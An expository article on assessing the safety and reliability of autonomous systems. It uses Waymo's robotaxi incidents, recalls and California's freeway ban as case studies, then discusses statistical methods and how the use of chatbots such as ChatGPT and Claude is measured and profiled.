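Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled all 3,791 vehicles that had run the system without these restrictions. In its May filing, Waymo described the restrictions as narrowing the system's "approved scope of operation" while it worked on a permanent fix.

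The restriction relied on conditions that the company could look up, such as the forecast and the location, in place of the one the cars handled badly, a flooded lane. These conditions don't predict flooding perfectly. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and many of the excluded roads will stay passable in the rain. Conditions can also change after the checks before a trip, so the vehicle still needs a way to get out of situations it can't handle.

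### Handing over, asking for help and stopping

A Level 3 system can hand over control to the driver if it gives enough warning. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 kilometres an hour will travel about 280 metres before they do. The system can give that much notice of the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but not of a fog bank that its sensors detect only at 100 metres.

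A robotaxi has no driver to take over. When Waymo's software is unsure, it can send a question to remote staff. This remote assistance needs a working data connection and enough staff to answer. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the car's own software might reject everything the staff recommend.

Smith objects that the SAE standard sets no minimum safety requirement for a minimal risk condition. A car parked at the roadside is plainly safer than one stopped in a junction. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it waits for help by pausing in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not.

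### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo's software was already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

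The cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. During the blackout, they sent so many at once that a backlog built up, and Waymo accepts that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Smith describes images of robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, some blocking other robotaxis. Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

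A calculation with invented figures shows how a queue like this can form. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs a minute of a remote worker's time once every four hours. That makes 250 requests an hour, and ten workers can answer 600. If each car's need for help is independent of the others', more than ten cars will need it at once only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

In a blackout, each moving car might meet ten dark signals an hour and ask about one of them, so the whole fleet would send 1,000 requests an hour. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 600 an hour. By then about 400 cars are standing still, and each waits about 40 minutes for an answer.

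Ten hours of such blackouts a year would raise the city's average demand only from 250 requests an hour to 251, so a planner who looked at the average would see no reason to hire more staff. But the number of staff needed depends on how many requests arrive at once, which neither a list of permitted conditions nor a table of average frequencies includes.

No number of tests of one car at one dark signal would have exposed the problem either. Testers would have had to treat a whole fleet in a citywide blackout as a single demand. The 7,000 crossings don't give a failure rate because they include only successes. Calculating one would also require deciding whether a car that blocked the street for ten minutes before crossing safely had failed.

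Waymo points to the severity of the event, which led the city's emergency department to advise residents to stay at home. It says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Smith considers the conditions unusual but foreseeable. A federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport in late 2024, and Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for plans covering lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

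Waymo's main technical change was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the number of requests. The crossings may also become less safe, depending on how often staff used to stop a car from making a mistake. Waymo gives no figure for that.

Smith thinks it may also be a mistake to treat each car as independent. If one robotaxi is blocking five others, staff should answer its request first, but a system that handles requests in order of arrival won't prioritize it. Under rules that California updated in April 2026, emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must also answer calls from those officials within 30 seconds. The 30-second rule covers officials'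 calls, so it does not guarantee a stranded car a quick answer.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed. The main source for the spring incidents is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and updated in July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures from the November recall documents.

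| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides, then recalled 4,488 vehicles |

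The two recall totals cover different groups of vehicles. The June recall applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation system, the one capable of driverless freeway trips, while the November recall also included the sixth generation.

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing the entry ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's filing attributes this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better recognition alone would not have kept the cars out if the software still put too much weight on other hazards.

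The June update addressed both causes. It improved how well the cars recognized construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also took steps to keep its cars away from planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to the filing, although *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), from the news site MyNewsLA, puts the return in late July.

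Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The update of 6 November was meant to reduce their exposure to such lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the November filing that three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, describes three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, an incident its spokesperson dated to 5 November in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). If both dates are right, these were separate incidents, and the Burlingame cars are among the eight from before the update.

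These counts make it hard to tell whether the June update helped. Eleven entries in 40 days is a rate of about 1 in 90 if the cars met 1,000 closures in that time, and about 1 in 9,000 if they met 100,000. The fleet was growing, so the number of closures it met probably rose. The entries do show that the update had not removed the problem, and that the company had resumed freeway driving without finding this out.

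Something similar happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The affected cars already had new software by then. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it was in place.

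### How California cut the domain back

The DMV approves the domain in which Waymo may carry passengers in California. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with another state regulator, records that the DMV approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, adding areas including San Diego and Sacramento. Less than a year later, the DMV removed the freeways from that domain.

The restriction took effect on 11 November 2026 and became public on 17 November. It bars Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, under its permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. The department found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". It cited the Burlingame closure and another incident on Interstate 280, in which a Waymo car appeared to try to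 get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's spokesman as saying that these incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain". By that wording, the cars were inside their domain when they failed and entered construction zones, so even a monitor that perfectly detected when a car left its domain would not have stopped them.

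The department could have excluded construction zones and left the freeways open. But a car can obey that rule only if it recognises a construction zone, which these cars had failed to do. It needs only a map to stay off freeways. The ban also covers freeway miles without roadworks, so some passengers now have longer trips. It doesn't cover roadworks or police officers on ordinary streets. Waymo's other November recall concerned junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. It came after a car followed an officer's directions, something temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed.

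The ban was also easy to carry out because Waymo owns every affected car and could change the whole fleet itself. In April it had applied the flood restrictions to all its cars within a day. A manufacturer that had sold the same cars to thousands of people would have had to contact the owners, and some might have put off the update.

The DMV's authority covers only California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Potter names Phoenix, Miami and Austin in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Keeping the cars off freeways is the remedy for the closed-lane recall until Waymo has a software fix.

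Waymo says the closed-lane entries happened in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. It calls the recalls standard steps in its safety process, and says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The regulator's finding doesn't contradict these claims. A car can have a low average injury rate over all its miles and still be dangerous to a road crew, because closed lanes make up a tiny share of those miles.

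The DMV has not published how many closures Waymo's cars must pass correctly. By the 3/p rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Those closures would have to be reasonably independent, but the entries so far came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. All the cars run much the same software, so if one drives between a particular set of cones, the next may well do the same. A thousand cars passing one well-marked closure would therefore be much weaker evidence than one car passing a thousand different closures. Waymo can still collect some of that evidence on freeways, because it still tests there with trained specialists behind the wheel.

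## Widening the conditions of use on the strength of operating experience

A company can't drive hundreds of millions of test miles before it carries its first passenger, but it can start with a few vehicles in a narrow domain and add vehicles or widen the domain if they perform well. The first passengers, and the people around them, then face a risk that nobody has measured yet. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may set a looser requirement for a system's early life, but they want those who set it to present it as a judgement about acceptable risk rather than overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

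### Starting from a partial belief

Before a system enters service, its engineers usually have some evidence that it is safe, such as design reviews, simulations and tests of its emergency braking. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few engineers could derive from that evidence. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. They then assume the least favourable distribution that fits this belief and update it on the operating record.

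Under the least favourable distribution, a 1 per cent doubt can mean a 1 in 100 chance of failure on the next demand, as it can with a new version of a program that might be worse than the old one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that an expert who is 99 per cent sure the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 can't avoid this problem by claiming only a rate of 1 in 1,000.

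A fallback claim helps a great deal. In an example from Strigini (2025), the assessor is 90 per cent sure of a rate of 1 in 10 million and otherwise expects 1 in 100, which gives about 1 in 1,000 overall. If the assessor could defend 1 in 10,000 as the fallback, the overall figure would improve to about 1 in 100,000.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to automated cars. Human driving has a death rate of p = 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a carmaker aims for a hundredth of that rate, ε = 1.09 per 10 billion miles, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that it has succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

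The least favourable distribution gives a 90 per cent chance to a car that only just meets the maker's goal and a 10 per cent chance to one that is only just worse than human drivers. A far more dangerous car would probably kill someone during the test, so the slightly unacceptable one is the hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death,

**confidence = 0.9 · (1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9 · (1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − p)ⁿ]**

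Confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. An assessor who began with only 10 per cent confidence that the maker had met its goal would need 476 million miles.

The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90 per cent confidence, and such judgements can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. The method can also require more miles than RAND's once people have died. To claim a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' assessor would need 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

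### How a safe period supports a longer one

A regulator deciding whether a fleet may run for another year needs to know the chance of a mishap in that year, not the fleet's lifetime failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate the chance of getting through a limited further period without a mishap. They start from the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and assume the worst-case failure rate if it has any.

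Suppose that confidence that a system has no fault that could cause a mishap is 92 per cent before it enters service, and that it then completes 1,000 trips safely. A fault that often causes mishaps would probably have caused one by now, and a fault that very rarely causes them probably won't cause one soon. The worst case for the next 5,000 trips is in between, at about one mishap in 2,800 trips. A system with that fault has a 70 per cent chance of completing the first 1,000 trips safely, so the safe record lowers the probability of the fault only from 8 to 5.7 per cent. If the fault is there, it has an 83 per cent chance of causing a mishap in the next 5,000 trips. The overall probability of a mishap in those trips is 0.057 × 0.83, or just under 5 per cent.

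The assessor can therefore be 95 per cent confident of 5,000 more safe trips. If the system completes those, it will have made 6,000 safe trips, and the assessor can be equally confident of another 30,000. The total risk across all stages can never exceed the 8 per cent chance that the system had a fault to begin with, so it does not grow by 5 per cent at each stage.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run safely for two years, which supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation, or ten years for a fleet of that size. If ten vehicles then enter service every month, the allowance covers only about ten months. If three are added each month for the first year, the time covered stays above 15 months. In both cases, the time covered grows again as the larger fleet builds up a safe record.

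Bishop and colleagues think it could be reasonable to be highly confident that a self-driving lorry in a mine, with a simple and well-checked emergency stop, has no dangerous faults. They do not think this for cars on public roads, where they offer only an approximate version of the calculation for the first test vehicles. The calculation requires the vehicle and its use to stay the same. A single mishap destroys the confidence because it proves that a fault exists.

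### Repairing faults as they appear

Any large fleet of cars will eventually have mishaps. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks how much harm faults can do if engineers try to repair each one whenever it causes a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, a fault causes 1/r failures on average before it is gone. For software with N dangerous faults, where a fraction a of dangerous failures lead to an accident,

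**expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime ≤ N · a / r**

The failure rate does not appear in this bound because Bishop assumes that the operator grounds the fleet after every failure until the repair attempt is over. A frequent fault reaches the limit sooner than a rare one, but the limit is the same for both.

Bishop gives the example of an aircraft system with one dangerous fault. Each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of leading investigators to diagnose and repair the fault, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. The expected number of failures is then at most 10, and the expected number of accidents is at most 0.01. If repairs take three months and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, the bound on accidents rises to 0.021. Without repairs, the expected number of accidents for the same fleet would be about 1.6 in five years if the software failed once in 10,000 hours.

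Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this argument. Early users may also face a much higher risk than later ones. The argument requires an estimate of the number of undiscovered faults, and it assumes that repairs add no new ones, which is doubtful for systems that learn from data. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated attempts to correct such a system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. Waymo's cars, for instance, kept entering closed freeway lanes after an update meant to prevent it.

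### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo is the fullest real example of gradually widening the conditions of use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. On its safety data site, Waymo compares the cars' crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers.

Waymo counts its vehicles' crashes from the reports that federal regulators require. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police, but does not adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

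| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

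Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, and chance alone could easily make that one or six. The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger, with about 3 against an expected 58. Applying that reduction to deaths assumes that the share of serious crashes that are fatal is similar for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver, though these results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

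### What outside researchers make of it

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can recalculate the results from published data. Insurance claims also support these results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates and finds the two approaches consistent.

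The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from an earlier period. In the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a driving error.

Other criticisms concern the benchmark. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo's cars do better than the present mix of drivers, but not how they compare with a careful, sober driver. It doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate that may not suit each city, but removing it would only reduce the 82 per cent to about 74. Waymo also pools the results from all its software releases, so a recent release could be worse than the average.

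Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. These objections do not refute the result for those roads, but they limit where else it applies.

### Freeways, snow and new cities

Miles driven on city streets give a failure rate only for the situations that arise there. Freeways have other situations, such as high-speed merging and lane closures marked only by cones. A car at 65 mph also has nearly five times the energy of one at 30, so a mistake that dents a bumper in town could kill someone on a freeway. The record also lacks driving in snow, because none of Waymo's five areas gets an appreciable amount.

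Human crash rates in a new city are a poor guide to how the software will do there. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 and 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance, so Los Angeles does not seem to be easier for them.

Early results in a new city are also weak evidence about serious crashes. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. They have since driven 8.6 million miles in the city without a serious-injury crash, which the company's site shows as a 100 per cent reduction. Drivers who matched the human benchmark would have about a 15 per cent chance of driving that far without such a crash.

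Before applying evidence from the old conditions to the new ones, an assessor needs a reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous for this system. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the strength of that reason matters. Suppose the car in their example has driven its 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim about City B.

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous than City A | Further deathless miles needed in City B |
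|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car is no worse in City B than in City A, the car must drive more miles in City B than it did in City A. The assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the car met the maker's goal in City A, but has only this weaker belief about City B. Driving further in City A eventually stops helping the case for City B, because the car might be almost perfect in City A and still unacceptable in City B.

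Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through the easier case of a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse conditions fall from 14 to 9 per cent of scenarios, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 safe winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. A move from summer to winter would be harder to justify, since the new conditions are probably worse.

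For a freeway, the assessor would have to list how it differs from city streets and find evidence on each difference from test tracks, realistic simulations and drives with a specialist at the wheel, and the list could still omit something. Waymo relies partly on the broader argument that good results in existing areas build confidence in its process for approving new ones. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects, success in five areas out of five would give a 6 in 7 chance of success in a sixth, if the sixth is comparable. The freeway ban is a reason not to treat a new type of road as comparable.

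### What staged widening needs

These arguments and Waymo's experience suggest five conditions for widening a system's use in stages:

- Each failure does limited harm. The operator learns from failures in service, so the worst plausible one has to be something society can bear. If one failure could be catastrophic, no first stage is small enough.
- Somebody notices failures and records what kind they were. A crash leaves damage and a report, but a near miss may leave neither. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that lump together missed dangers and false alarms can make even a cautious assessor dangerously optimistic.
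- The operator can withdraw or restrict every copy quickly, and doing so stops the harm. Waymo restricted its whole fleet within a day of the flooding incident. Bishop's bound gets weaker the longer a faulty system stays in use.
- The system and its use stay similar enough for the evidence from one stage to apply to the next. If either changes, somebody has to show that the change is unlikely to make things worse.
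- Use grows no faster than the evidence supports. A fleet that multiplies tenfold in a month can have more mishaps than its safe record gave anyone reason to expect, before the operator has time to react.

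## Whether the use of general-purpose AI can be measured and listed

Expanding a system's use in stages requires a record of how it has been used. Waymo can look up where each of its cars has driven. Chatbot companies also have extensive records, because every request passes through their computers, but the requests are private and far too numerous for staff to read. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore use AI models to sort conversations into categories and publish the totals.

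### What people ask ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied a random sample of messages that people on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains that no researcher read the messages. Software removed personal information, AI models assigned each message to a category, and the researchers could run only approved queries on the results. Harvard Gazette (2025) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* report how the main topics changed over a year. The last row of the table is what remains after the other rows are counted.

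| Topic | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Everything else | 21% | 23% |

The total variation distance between the two columns is 12 percentage points. The change is larger when messages are divided by whether they relate to work. The share unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent, so the distance between the full profiles must be at least 17 points. A test set that matched use in 2024 would have matched it poorly a year later, even though the share for practical guidance had hardly changed.

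These figures also depend on how well the models sort messages. The researchers checked the models' sorting against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of volunteered conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed with each other. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages, so 149 conversations with that mix would include about six on programming.

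### Clio and the Economic Index

OpenAI's researchers wrote their categories in advance, whereas *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that derives categories from the conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places summaries with similar meanings close together, and divides the embeddings into clusters. A model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. The system discards clusters from too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any that still contain private information.

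Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The largest broad category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 per cent. The broad categories contained thousands of narrower clusters, including one for running fantasy role-playing games and another for modelling traffic flow.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful topics, it assigned 84 per cent correctly. This is accurate enough to measure large categories, but in a rare category the errors can outnumber the true cases. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is about making a certain poison, and that a classifier recognises all of these but also mislabels 1 in 1,000 of the others. The measured share will be 11 in 10,000,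 eleven times the true share.

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to O\*NET, a US database of the tasks involved in each occupation. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), found more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai. The table combines its figures with those of the March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). The programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to Claude.

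| Sample | Share of the ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | Share of the ten commonest tasks, API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Between November and February, coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Anthropic attributes this partly to students' winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. The holiday effect will reverse when term starts, but the change due to casual users may last.

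Each of these samples covered about a week. For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found regular cycles. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An assessor could include these cycles in a profile, but a sample from one week in February would miss the April surge in tax questions.

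### Programming interfaces and agents

Businesses use the API for a different mix of tasks than people use chat for. Anthropic's September 2025 edition compared the two by the occupations that normally perform each task.

| Type of work | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 36% | 44% |
| Office and administrative support | 8% | 10% |
| Sales | 2% | 4% |
| Education and libraries | 12% | 4% |
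| Arts, design and media | 8% | 5% |

The first three rows add up to 46 per cent of chat and 58 per cent of API use, so the two profiles differ by at least 12 points. The mix of topics in ChatGPT use changed by about as much in a year. About 5 per cent of API use involved developing and evaluating AI systems. API use can also change quickly. In the three months to February 2026, the shares for automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled.

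Agents make it harder to decide what to count. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and the Economic Index labels each as a separate task. If 100 people each ask for a recipe and one agent makes 100 calls to repair a program, programming accounts for half of the requests but less than 1 per cent of the jobs. A failure rate per call would also be a poor measure of how often the agent completes a repair.

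The same label can cover very different demands. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, which gave the user 12 chances to correct a mistake before the final version. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* also reports a difference across 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions but 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code.

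### From usage tables to an operational profile

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's study as the most comprehensive data on how groups of people use ChatGPT, and notes that it fits the idea of an operational profile. The study lists kinds of demand and how often each occurs, but demands of the same kind can have very different chances of failure.

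The category "writing" includes both birthday messages and instructions for taking a medicine. A model could write excellent birthday messages but get the dose wrong, and its failure rate for writing would then depend on how often people ask for each. Even a much narrower category can hide large differences. In Zhao's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. An assessor who knows only how often people ask for help with reading can't tell which score to expect.

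Zhao lists other things that a profile for a language model would have to include, such as the user's language and expertise, the earlier conversation, and any documents the model has to read or retrieve. The combinations multiply, as those of road and weather conditions do in an operational design domain. With 3,000 tasks, 15 languages, 5 types of attachment, 4 lengths of conversation and 10 sets of tools, there are 9 million combinations, so a sample of a million conversations could not include one of each.

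Much use also goes unrecorded or unpublished. The ChatGPT study covers only consumer plans. The published Clio results leave out business customers and the API, and some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their data. The later API figures include only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own computer without sending the developer any record of that use.

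If a fifth of all use is unlogged, a task that makes up 1 per cent of logged use could make up from 0.8 to 20.8 per cent of the total. Surveys could narrow that range, though people who want to hide their use are unlikely to answer them. Outside researchers have even less data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and the public datasets lean towards casual conversations.

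### The chance of meeting an unseen kind

Even a provider with complete logs needs to know how much of next month's use will be of kinds that the logs don't contain. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate this. If a sample of n demands includes N₁ kinds that occur exactly once, then

**chance that the next demand is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/n**

For example, if a million conversations include 30,000 kinds that occur exactly once, the chance that the next conversation is of a new kind is about 30,000/1,000,000, or 3 per cent.

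This works because any conversation in the sample can be taken out and treated as the next to arrive. None of the other 999,999 is of the same kind only if that kind occurred once in the full sample, which is true for 30,000 of the million conversations.

The algebra gives the same answer. A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n independent draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected value of N₁, and dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the nth draw is of a kind not seen in the first n − 1.

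If people used a model for 3,000 equally common kinds of task, the chance that the next conversation involved a new kind would fall below 1 in 10,000 after about 28,000 conversations. Real use is far more uneven. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, the least common 80 per cent of task categories made up 12.7 per cent of Claude.ai use. When so many kinds of task are rare, a larger sample includes second examples of many kinds that had appeared once, but also new kinds that are rarer still.

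The next table shows the effect for an invented distribution, in which the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(4/3).

| Conversations in the sample | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33,000 | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 185,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 million | 1.04 million | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 5.8 million | 0.6% |

Here, collecting ten times as many conversations reduces the chance of a new kind by less than half. Reducing it to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many. If 3 per cent of demands are of unseen kinds, the overall failure rate could be up to 3 percentage points higher than the rate measured in tests on the known kinds.

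The estimate also assumes that the next conversation comes from the same distribution as the sample. A count made in February can't include kinds of request that arise only in April, or only after the provider adds a feature.

Nobody can calculate the estimate from the published tables, because they omit every kind of task or request that occurred only once. For privacy, Anthropic leaves out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts in the sample, and any cluster of requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. But Anthropic could publish the number of kinds that occurred once without describing any of them.

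### How finely to divide the demands

The Good-Turing estimate depends on what counts as a kind. An assessor could divide the same million conversations in any of these ways, with invented counts:

| What counts as one kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topic | 0 | about 0% |
| Work task | 300 | 0.03% |
| Task, language and type of attachment | 30,000 | 3% |
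| Exact wording of the conversation | 900,000 | 90% |

Anthropic's reports fit the second row fairly well. Almost all the tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier one. This is evidence of regularity at that level, but the tasks were identified by matching conversations to an existing list of occupational tasks. If someone uses Claude for something that no occupation includes, the classifier may assign it to the nearest task on the list, and the list will still look complete.

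Clio does not rely on a fixed list, but its analysts choose how many clusters it makes. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a "continuous manifold", meaning that one type shades into the next, so there is no true number of types that could be found by taking a larger sample.

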